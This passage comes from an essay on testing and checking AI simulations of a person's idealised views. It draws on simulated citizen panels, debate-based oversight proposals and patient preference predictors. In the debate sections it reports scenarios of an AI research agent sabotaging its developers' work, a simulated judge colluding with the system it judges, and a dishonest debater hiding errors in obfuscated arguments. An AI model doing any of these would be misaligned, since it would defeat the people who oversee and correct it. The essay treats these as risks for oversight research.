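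Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as much as it had fallen in real people who spent their time on politics. The researchers concluded that political content makes the two models behave differently from each other. The result also means that both models broke the rule about irrelevant reading, so part of their response to the political briefings may not have come from learning.

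The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the real voters also talked in small groups and heard from competing experts, while the models mainly read. Jang and colleagues included a debate and used mostly newer models. They tested the models on a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records. The citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

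Among the real panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the material and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. In the six simulated panels, support started between 29 and 89 per cent. After the debates it was between 31 and 49 per cent, so all six ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. The debates shifted support in some panels by as much as 18 percentage points.

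All six models could state what the real panel had recommended when asked directly, but failed to reproduce it when simulating the panel. This knowledge might have distorted their answers, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the real panel.

These results are poor, but each simulated Korean citizen had only an age, sex, province, occupation and party. Park's results suggest that a long interview with Maria would give the program a better starting point, though they don't show that it would predict her changes better. Jang and colleagues also had only the panel's totals for the later stages, and in a real panel many people can change sides in opposite directions without affecting the total.

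The council could run a more personal version of the test. Suppose Maria gave a long interview about public spending ten years ago, before she trained as a nurse. Engineers could build a simulation from that interview, put it through the training, and compare its opinions with hers today. Gu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AI researchers, with discouraging results. Some medical researchers likewise test predictions of patients' wishes by asking people who can still answer.

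If a program fails to predict such changes, the council has good reason to distrust its 40 million. If its errors are consistent, the council may be able to correct them, as Wali and Tayyab suggest for models that overshoot. For example, if the simulation had exaggerated the effect of discussion by a factor of five in every earlier poll, the council could divide Maria's simulated rise by five. This assumes that the same factor applies to a year of study as to a few days of discussion. Passing the test shows only that a program can predict changes of the size, length and subject tested.

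### Agreement between several simulators

Another test is to order simulations of Maria from three companies and see whether the simulations agree. If there is a single right answer and they disagree, at least one is wrong, but it is harder to say how much agreement would show.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when several tests exist for a disease but none is reliable enough to serve as a reference standard. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who is ill, by giving both to two groups with different rates of disease. Their method is a form of latent class analysis, in which "latent" means that nobody observes the true class (here, ill or healthy).

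The six unknowns are the disease rate in each group and, for each test, the rates at which it misses sick people and raises false alarms. In each group, the two tests can give four combinations of results. Their proportions add up to 100 per cent, so three of them determine the fourth. Two groups therefore supply six figures, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns. The calculation assumes that the tests work equally well in both groups and that they make their errors independently, so that the second test is no more likely to miss a sick patient whom the first missed than any other sick patient.

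The value of agreement between simulators depends heavily on their independence. Suppose the council asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether to build the barrier, and each of three independent simulators is right 80 per cent of the time. All three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all three are wrong in 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 52 per cent of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98.5 per cent of the time (51.2 ÷ 52).

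The council can even estimate the 80 per cent from the answers alone. If two independent simulators have accuracies a and b, whichever answer is true, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose that over many questions each pair agrees 68 per cent of the time. The left side is then 0.36. With three simulators there are three such equations, and together they give 2a − 1 = 0.6 for each simulator, or an accuracy of 80 per cent. They also allow −0.6, or 20 per cent, because simulators that are wrong 80 per cent of the time agree just as often. To choose the first solution, the council has to assume that its simulators do better than guessing.

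If the three share all their errors, they always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time, and the formula would give their accuracy as 100 per cent.

The formula can also be badly wrong when the simulators share only some of their errors. Suppose all three give the same wrong answer to 10 per cent of questions, because they learned from the same misleading articles, and make independent errors on the rest. Each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. They are unanimous 73 per cent of the time and right in 86 per cent of those cases. The formula would estimate each simulator's accuracy at 90 per cent, and the council would conclude that unanimous verdicts were right 99.9 per cent of the time. The council couldn't detect the mistake from the rate of agreement, because three independent simulators with an accuracy of about 90 per cent would agree just as often.

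Language models probably share errors, because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. In the Korean experiment, for example, six models from four companies started far apart, but after the debates they all ended up on the wrong side. Someone who didn't know the real result might have taken their agreement for strong confirmation.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also tried a rule that accepted a program's answer only if a language model reached the same answer by reading the rules and records, without running any program. For the programs written by Claude models, this reduced wrong answers from 277 to 33, but it also reduced the share of questions with an accepted answer from 90 to 67 per cent. When the researchers added a worker, Vouch approved nothing, while the agreement rule still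 accepted answers to 47 per cent of the questions, and none of those answers was wrong. The model that read the records was also a Claude model, but reading the records and running a program probably produce different errors. The council might similarly compare a simulation based on Maria's interview with a statistical forecast based on neighbours who really had spent a year studying floods.

The council can also measure shared errors on questions Maria can answer now. If two simulators are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 per cent of questions. If both are wrong on 15 per cent, the council shouldn't treat their agreement as independent evidence. Simulators that pass this test might still share other errors about the idealised Maria.

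Even a sound analysis doesn't show what the simulators agree about. It finds a hidden cause that explains their answers. The council hopes this cause is the idealised Maria's opinion, but it could be the opinion of the sort of person who writes long articles about flood policy.

### Building a standard step by step

Thermometers once had the same problem as Maria's simulation. To check that the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly as it gets hotter, an inventor needs to know the temperature, which requires a thermometer. This is the same circle as the experimenter's regress, yet people now measure temperature very accurately. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explained how that became possible in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

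People first judged temperature by touch, which is a poor guide. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in hot water. But touch was good enough to pick out instruments whose liquid rose when something became obviously hotter. These instruments were more consistent than touch, so people began to trust them over their own hands in doubtful cases. Later inventors marked the levels for freezing and boiling water and divided the space between them into degrees.

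Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees disagree in between, so alcohol shows about 44 when mercury shows 50. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer whose individual instruments agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers did much better. Regnault could therefore rule out mercury thermometers at high temperatures without knowing the true temperature.

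Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one that mostly agrees with it, and then use the new standard to correct the old one. John Rawls described a similar process in ethics, called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit each other until the two are consistent.

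Chang wrote about thermometers, so applying his account to simulated people is an analogy. The council could start with judgements that Maria and almost everyone she knows would make without hesitation, and use them to choose a small improvement, such as a weekend of discussion with good information. Real residents would go through it, and engineers would adjust the simulation until it predicted the results. The residents' improved judgements would help the council design a month of study, and then a year. At each stage, the council could reject a procedure that overturned most of what people had been sure of, or one that gave very different results when different staff ran it.

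This seems reasonable as long as real people go through each stage. But simulations can agree on the judgements everyone shares and still disagree about other cases, just as thermometers can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and differ in between. Practically everyone thinks it would be wrong to flood the poorest streets for fun, but that doesn't settle how much to spend on people who will live in 200 years.

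It is also risky to extend a new standard beyond the range where it overlaps with an old one. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He linked his scale to the mercury thermometer at lower temperatures and extended it upwards. His scale put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but it is about 1,760. Later scientists found the error because they had several other ways to measure high temperatures. The council could not check the results of a thousand years of reflection this way, because it would have only simulations.

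Another difference is that each stage of idealisation changes the people who judge the next one, whereas a thermometer doesn't change what boiling means. Suppose Maria's figure rises by 5 per cent at each stage and she approves every step. After 60 stages, her original 20 million has become about 374 million, which the actual Maria might call value drift. Scientists could always check a thermometer for drift against boiling water, but the council has nothing as stable to check against. Chang claims only that iteration can make a standard more precise, more consistent and more widely useful, not that it must lead to the truth. A set of values could improve in all these respects and no longer be Maria's. The council could show the actual Maria the result of every stage and ask whether she still accepts it, but the reasons may eventually become too long or too strange for her to judge.

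## Having real people check the verdict or the reasoning

Maria can't tell the council what she would think after a year of study, but she can say whether she would let it act on the figure of 40 million. She can also read a page of the simulated reasoning and say whether it makes sense to her. Several proposals for checking powerful AI systems work this way, replacing a question about an idealised person that nobody can answer with one that a real person can.

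### A last judge with a veto

Between friends, asking is usually enough to check a guess about what someone would want. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too keen to run each other's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. By this standard, the council should drop the 40 million if Maria hears the reasons and says no.

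Yudkowsky is much less sure about applying this standard to an AI that carries out coherent extrapolated volition. He considers letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before they irrevocably start the AI, or appointing a Last Judge to inspect it in their place. The Last Judge would be someone unusually tolerant and broad-minded, who would return a single bit, 1 or 0.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that this gives people from the past a veto over the future. An American from 1800 might be horrified by the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us however well things go, because things will get better.

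This makes the judge's horror harder to interpret as the period of reflection gets longer. Suppose one simulated verdict in five is faulty. After a weekend of simulated study, faulty verdicts shock Maria 90 per cent of the time and sound ones 5 per cent of the time. If a verdict shocks her, the probability that it is faulty is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

After a thousand simulated years, 90 per cent of faulty verdicts still shock her, but now so do 60 per cent of sound ones. Her shock raises the probability of a fault only from 20 to 27 per cent. A veto would still be useful, since only 6 per cent of the verdicts she let through would be faulty, but it would reject most of the sound ones. It also works only if faulty verdicts usually look bad, so she would not veto a siren world, the attractive but terrible future that Armstrong described.

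Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone would be good at checking the verdict. He imagines a judge who sees parents weeping over infants lost to some future arrangement, reads a wise philosophical justification for it, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote ten questions like this, he would not get ten correct answers.

He would therefore let the judge stop the AI but not adjust it. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A judge who can adjust the outcome until it looks right is choosing it. Repeated vetoes have a similar effect, so he suggests allowing the programmers about three tries. Picking one of three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Picking one of sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needs that many attempts should rethink the strategy. If the program's figures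 for Maria ranged from 5 million to 400 million and a councillor could reject fifteen of them, the council would probably end up with a figure close to the one that councillor already wanted.

Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge would be necessary. His general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. The council can't apply this rule to the 40 million, because it has no way to see whether the simulation judges these things better than Maria does.

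### Approving one step at a time

Someone who can't judge a distant result may still be able to judge a small step towards it. The council could show Maria each small change in the simulated Maria's opinions and continue only if she approved. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) tells a story about how this could go wrong.

Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and value other people more. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why he should value humans above animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Sentience has no clear boundary, so Armstrong 4 includes everything alive. Viruses show that life has no clear boundary either. Art and beauty also seem to be worth something, so Armstrong 5 decides to value all worthwhile things. Armstrong 6 notices that the right observer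 can find beauty in anything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides that the most moral thing he can do is destroy all life and keep whatever remains in permanent stasis.

Armstrong says only that something like this is possible. He may trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but he doesn't trust that person to want to be the right person, especially several stages later. He also doesn't think Armstrong 7's values are any better for having developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. An imaginary critic objects that, unlike torture, the path to Armstrong 7 is one Armstrong would have chosen for himself. Armstrong replies that he should take this as a warning and change the path.

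In a reply to Armstrong, Yudkowsky imagines showing the story to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation shouldn't work. The AI accepts the example, then asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation of the scene, the human admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI then asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

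Other readers tried to find the bad step. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is the sort of thing people feel they ought to say and is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Another thought the last step was plainly wrong, while the earlier ones had reasons behind them. A third was most struck by Armstrong 5, who plans to value all worthwhile things. This reader thought that amounted to valuing whatever is valuable, and that Armstrong 5 should be clever enough by then to notice. The readers disagreed about where the reasoning went wrong even though it had only seven short steps and nobody defended its conclusion. Maria would have thousands of steps, and the conclusion would give her no such sign that one of them was bad.

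The best objection to Armstrong's own conclusion comes from a reader who imagines an eighteenth-century white man refusing to support rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The reader agrees that the seven steps are ridiculous, but because of their reasoning rather than their conclusion. In this reader's view, Armstrong 1 may not know what his own values imply, so he shouldn't get a vote on the conclusion until he has gone through the arguments. Another reader compares him to children who realise that adults care more about work than play and start looking for a safe way to avoid growing up.

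As a safeguard, one reader suggested that an AI could treat a change in someone's values like any other action, work out where it would eventually lead, and refuse to start if the person as they are now would reject the result. The same reader pointed out that a committed racist would then never lose his racism, however much he might have learned. As a compromise, the AI could allow only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self. Another reader wanted to simulate an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 and go only as far as Armstrong 1 could be persuaded. But persuasion can include hypnosis and manipulation, which Armstrong 7 might consider perfectly ethical ways to communicate with a less advanced mind.

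Armstrong also suggested counting the different outcomes the process can reach. If ten trillion sets of starting values led to only a thousand outcomes, the result would depend more on the process than on the person. One reader replied that there may be far fewer good outcomes than starting points. The council could run the same check on its own program. If the simulations of a fisherman, a banker and Maria all finish at 40 million, the flood studies may be very persuasive, or the differences between the three people may have stopped affecting the program's results.

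I think the eighteenth-century example shows that people shouldn't reject a conclusion just because it shocks them. But then whether to accept it depends on the steps in the reasoning, and someone has to be able to find the bad steps.

### Debate between AI systems

One way to find a bad step is to reward somebody for finding it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

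In their example, the judge asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

The judge hears only one of the many debates Alice and Bob could have about Alaska and Bali. With six turns and ten possible replies at each, there are a million. But if Alice's answer were bad, a skilled Bob would have chosen a line of argument that exposed it. If he can't find one, that is evidence that the other 999,999 debates wouldn't have exposed it either. Similarly, a beginner who can't evaluate a single move in Go can learn something about which of two professionals is better from the final score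 of their game.

Irving and colleagues apply this to long simulations. Suppose Alice says what the simulated Maria believes at the end of her year and what she believed halfway through. If the result is wrong, one of the halves must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then gives Maria's beliefs in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After nine rounds they have reached a single day, because halving a year nine times leaves less than a day. They agree about what Maria believed that morning but disagree about that evening, so someone only has to check one day. According to a footnote in the paper, this version works only for deterministic simulations, which always produce the same result from the same starting point. A good simulation of Maria might not be deterministic.

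The paper includes a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues say this is essential, because two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. A debater who claims that the actual Maria distrusts the city's engineers can quote her interview. But if the debaters disagree about whether she would still distrust the engineers after eight months of study, neither has anything to show the judge.

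*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises later experiments, published up to 2024, that used people and language models as judges. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but this had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no such advantage. These results are only a rough guide, because today's much more capable systems may argue more honestly or deceive more skilfully. Still, the results suggest that debate would help more with questions about what is in Maria's interview than with questions about what she ought to conclude from it.

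### Checking a long computation with a few human judgements

In theory, the honest debater in the original proposal might have to carry out an astronomically long computation to refute a lie. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side does little more work than it would take to solve the problem properly, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

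They consider a computation of T steps. Most steps follow a mechanical rule, but some ask for a human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. The simplest version of the debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, ending with her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and the earlier lines it depends on, and asks a person if the step involves human judgement.
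4. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

If Alice is honest, every step is right and Bob has no error to point to. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because a computation whose steps are all correct gives the right answer. Bob can do the computation himself and point to the first place where hers differs. The human has to answer only a fixed number of questions, however many steps the computation has. In the theorem, the participants can also question separate copies of each debater, which can't coordinate their answers.

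Suppose the simulated Maria's year consists of 10,000 written steps. At step 4,212 she halves an estimate of how long the barrier will last, because the city's engineers misled people on her street. This step depends on step 310, which describes what the engineers did, and step 4,198, which gives the estimate. Bob objects that step 4,198 attributes the estimate to a university, not to the engineers. The council shows the real Maria these three steps and asks whether she would halve the estimate, which means she answers one question instead of 10,000. She says no, so Alice loses the debate and the council has no reason to accept the 40 million.

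People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for judgements that vary. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who say it has such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. When a step could go either way, the debaters generate a random number together to decide it, so neither can rig the result.

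This version needs an extra assumption, called K-Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much small differences in human judgement can affect the final answer:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement

If K is 1 and every judgement is off by at most 0.01, the probability of the final answer is off by less than 0.01. But small differences can add up, and in a computation of 10,000 steps K can be in the thousands. The bound is then useless to the council. The number of human judgements also grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 here. If reading the economists in March can make the simulated Maria reject the philosophers in June, K may be far too large.

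A "fixed number" of human judgements can also be very large. With the constants in the paper's description of the protocol, a K of 1 would require 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers about the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs like this, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones. But Alice's estimate has to be right to within 1/600, and even an ordinary survey would need about 350,000 answers to measure a proportion that accurately. The council can't ask Maria the same question 350,000 times, because she would remember her first answer. Asking 350,000 other people would measure their answers rather than hers.

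The theorem also requires that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that there is a written argument people could check in full if they had enough time. Without such an argument, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an obfuscated one, which contains a mistake that would take the honest debater far too long to find. The theorem measures correctness against the human judgements themselves, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it could be extended to cases in which people answer some of the questions wrongly.

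### Errors in the judge and in the simulation of the judge

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, address the problem of wrong judgements. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Its developers would train it through debate and keep training it while it was in use.

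Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that is far too expensive to run. This process would work through every argument and every counterargument, and ask a simulated human judge to assess the end of each line. Their case needs debate to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process to give mostly true answers. The second claim depends heavily on the simulated judges. Random mistakes should average out, so the concern is systematic error, which has two parts:

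simulated judgement − truth = (simulated judgement − human judgement) + (human judgement − truth)

Suppose old records show that 60 per cent of concrete barriers last a century. Real people shown the usual evidence estimate 70 per cent on average, and simulated people estimate 75 per cent. The simulation is 5 points above the real people, who are 10 points above the records, so the simulation's total error is 15 points.

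To limit the error that comes from human judges, Buhl and colleagues propose running trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are available. But people who judge these debates well may still judge badly on other subjects. Where there are no such answers, researchers could look for known biases, but they might miss undiscovered ones. It is also unclear how small the error would have to be.

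The accuracy of the simulation is easier to measure, because people can judge the same debates as their simulations. The main fear is that the simulated judge misrepresents people on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the system it is judging. Developers could try to show that it can't deceive in this way, but Buhl and colleagues aren't sure this would work for a very capable judge. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

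They make this part easier by leaving out questions that involve value judgements, which the council can't do. It can measure how far a simulation of present-day Maria is from the real Maria, but there are no records of how much a flooded home in 200 years really matters. If the right answer is whatever the idealised Maria would say, the human error is the difference between her answer and the actual Maria's, which is what the council ordered the simulation to find out.

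Checking only the ends of arguments can also miss tricks in the middle. A debater might use "harm" to mean flooded homes in one branch and lost money in another, and each branch could look fine to the person who checked it. Questioning separate copies of the debater can expose this. The type of debate Buhl and colleagues had in mind doesn't include that safeguard, though it may deal better with obfuscated arguments. In that version, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. If the answer is too sensitive to small changes in these estimates, the debate returns no answer. That is sensible, but it could happen often when the debate is about what somebody would conclude after a year of reflection.

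The safety case also assumes low stakes, meaning that a few wrong answers can't do much damage before the developers retrain the system. It aims to keep the share of wrong answers small, but a council that plans to build one very expensive barrier needs to know whether this particular answer is wrong. Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### One AI and a person who makes mistakes

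Most people who use a language model don't have a second one arguing against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when such a person can safely accept a claim. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. In their version, the verifier is a person who may make mistakes when checking.

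The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it. A failed check ends the process and the person rejects the claim. A passed check counts as evidence, and how much it counts depends on two numbers. One is q, the highest probability that a false claim would pass the check if the person did it properly. The other is c, the lowest probability that the person does it properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

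1 − c × (1 − q)

For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, a false claim has at most a 55 per cent chance of passing one check and at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing five in a row (0.55⁵). These limits hold however the AI adapts its answers, provided that q and c are right for every check. Extra checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI always answers well, a true claim is guaranteed only a 59 per cent chance of passing all five checks (0.9⁵).

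Breaking a claim into smaller checks can help if people are more reliable at small tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two large tables of numbers. A person who does the whole multiplication has at most a 6.2 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer. Five quick tests with random numbers, each of which catches at least half of all wrong answers if done properly, reduce that limit to 3.3 per cent. The guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer falls slightly, from 93.8 to 91.1 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is, and the full multiplication would also have met the targets if it were assumed to be somewhat easier.

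They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest with some pairs of models, but not with others. The questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that a model had been told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably a person would check the answers.

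The council would struggle to find a useful value of q. Suppose one of the 10,000 steps in Maria's year is wrong and she checks steps at random. Each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so she would need about 30,000 checks to bring the risk of missing it down to 5 per cent, which is more work than reading every step. A second AI that points to the bad step would save her nearly all of this work, which is why debate needs so few human judgements.

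Even then, someone has to be able to tell that the step is bad. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements that are definitely true or false. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against fixed records to see whether two sessions with the same speaker overlap. Some of Maria's steps are also definitely true or false, including the one about who produced the estimate, but a step in which she starts to care more about people she will never meet is not.

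### When the steps change the judge

In the debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the answer is guaranteed to be correct because each step is correct given the ones before it. The same standard applies to every step, just as the same rules of arithmetic apply throughout a multiplication with a million steps.

In Armstrong's story, the standard for each step is whether the current Armstrong approves of the next one, so the judge keeps changing. At the end, Armstrong 6 approves of Armstrong 7, but we can't infer from this what Armstrong 1 would think of him.

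The council could avoid this by asking the real Maria about every disputed step. But she could accept each small change and still object to the total, as with the figure that rose from 20 million to about 374 million in steps of 5 per cent. Later steps are also harder for her to judge. Suppose that at step 9,000 the simulated Maria decides to put the flood barrier ahead of the school roof, after months of talking to families who have lost their homes. The real Maria can read a summary of those months, but it won't affect her in the same way. To talk to the families for as long as the simulation did, she would have to take the year off that the simulation was meant to save her.

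Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their results cover any problem whose solutions people could verify through "extremely extensive human reflection". The reflection in their theorem consists of many separate questions to a judge whose standards stay the same, which differs from what the council wants. For a guarantee about idealised Maria, each step would have to meet a standard such as "Maria would accept this if she had been through everything that led up to it". Nobody can check a step against that standard without already having a good simulation of her.

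Even with a fixed standard, people may not be very good at judging steps of an argument in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The council can still use debate for the parts of Maria's year that don't depend on her values. Perhaps 9,960 of the 10,000 steps deal with facts, arithmetic and logic, and only 40 change how much she cares about something. The debaters could argue about the 9,960, and Maria could read all 40 herself, along with a description of where they start and end. The debaters should also be able to challenge how the council has sorted the steps. For example, a step that defines harm as lost income may look factual, but it makes a flood in the poorest streets count for less.

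If Maria objects to one of the 40 changes, the engineers can take it out and run the rest of the year again. If the figure moves from 40 million to 38 million, the council needn't worry much about that change. If it drops to 6 million, the verdict depends mostly on a change that the actual Maria rejects. She may be right, or she may object because she hasn't spent those months with the families.

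## Predicting what patients who cannot answer would choose

Unlike Maria, a patient in a coma can't read the simulated reasoning and object to it, but someone still has to decide whether the ventilator stays on. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a decision when doctors need one.

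In many countries, a surrogate, the relative or friend who decides for a patient who cannot answer, is supposed to use substituted judgement. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026), this involves both asking what the patient would choose and making the moral claim that the surrogate ought to choose the same. The patient's explicit instructions, such as a written advance directive, take priority. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the surrogate decides based on the patient's best interests.

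Predicting what a patient would choose if he could answer is a mild idealisation compared with Maria's year of study. Suppose Maria's father has a severe stroke. His doctors want to know what he would say if he could speak and understood his condition, not what he would think if he were wiser or better read. Someone still has to decide what else about him should change. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) discuss a patient whose terror of needles would make him refuse a drip. They think a prediction should ignore the fear and follow his deeper values. Few people would object there. But if Maria's father had always been horrified by the thought of depending on a machine, his horror might be a fear to ignore or his considered view of what makes life worth living, and his family could disagree about which.

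When a patient cannot answer, nobody can ask him whether a prediction of his choice is correct. Earp and colleagues point out that he may have left no record of his opinion, and that if he dies he will never give one. If he recovers, he can say what he thinks then, but the illness may have changed him so much that his answer differs from the one he would have given before it.

### How often relatives are wrong

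Funer and Hempeler cite a 2006 systematic review in which surrogates misjudged what the patient wanted in about a third of cases. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study in which family members correctly predicted whether a patient would agree to take part in critical care research only a little over half the time. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write that the accuracy of surrogates "seems to hover around chance" when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. This is compatible with the review's figure. For example, if surrogates were right in 83 per cent of easy cases and 51 per cent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, they would be right 67 per cent of the time overall.

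The studies in the review tested surrogates' predictions with hypothetical questions, because nobody knows what unconscious patients really wanted. A researcher might ask a man whether he would want a ventilator after a severe stroke, ask his daughter what he would say, and count how often their answers match. The reference standard is therefore the man's own forecast about a situation he isn't in. Earp and colleagues accept that such forecasts may differ from what people choose when the situation is real, partly because people like to give answers that make them look good.

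The difference could be large. Suppose a surrogate matches a patient's hypothetical answers 67 per cent of the time, and those answers match what the patient would really choose 80 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no questions, if the two kinds of error are independent, the surrogate is right about the real choice in

0.67 × 0.80 + 0.33 × 0.20 ≈ 0.60

or 60 per cent of cases. The second term covers the cases in which the surrogate and the patient's forecast disagree and the forecast is the one that is wrong. If the errors are not independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 47 to 87 per cent. It would be near the top if surrogates mostly disagreed with patients who were wrong about themselves. A daughter who has heard her father swear off hospitals for 30 years, and has driven him to one every time he was ill, may predict his choice better than he does, but the study would count her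 answer as a mistake.

Preferences also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life care in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. If Maria's father answered a questionnaire four years ago, even a perfect copy of his answers might not match what he would choose now.

### From surveys to a model of one person

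In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical program that would estimate what a patient wants from what similar people say they would want. (Wendler had also co-written the review of surrogates' accuracy.) They planned a large survey asking people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would choose in hypothetical situations. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered using the program as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence about the patient's values.

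Such a program can predict well with little information about any individual. If 75 per cent of men like Maria's father would refuse a ventilator, a program that always predicts refusal is right about 75 per cent of them, which is better than the relatives in the 2006 review. But it is wrong about every man who would accept one, even if his life clearly shows that he would. Critics add that respecting a patient means deciding for the patient's own reasons, and that Maria's father might be offended to learn that his postcode had affected whether he lived.

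Many people seem willing to accept that. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey of 1,169 respondents, in which 78.9 per cent would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not.

Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in 2024 to answer the critics. It would be a language model that developers fine-tune (train further) on material from one person, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and recorded conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about treatments or play a game that makes them choose between, for example, a longer life and a more comfortable one. The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others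 to reach the decision, and how sure they would be. Maria's father might care less about the ventilator than about sparing his daughter the decision.

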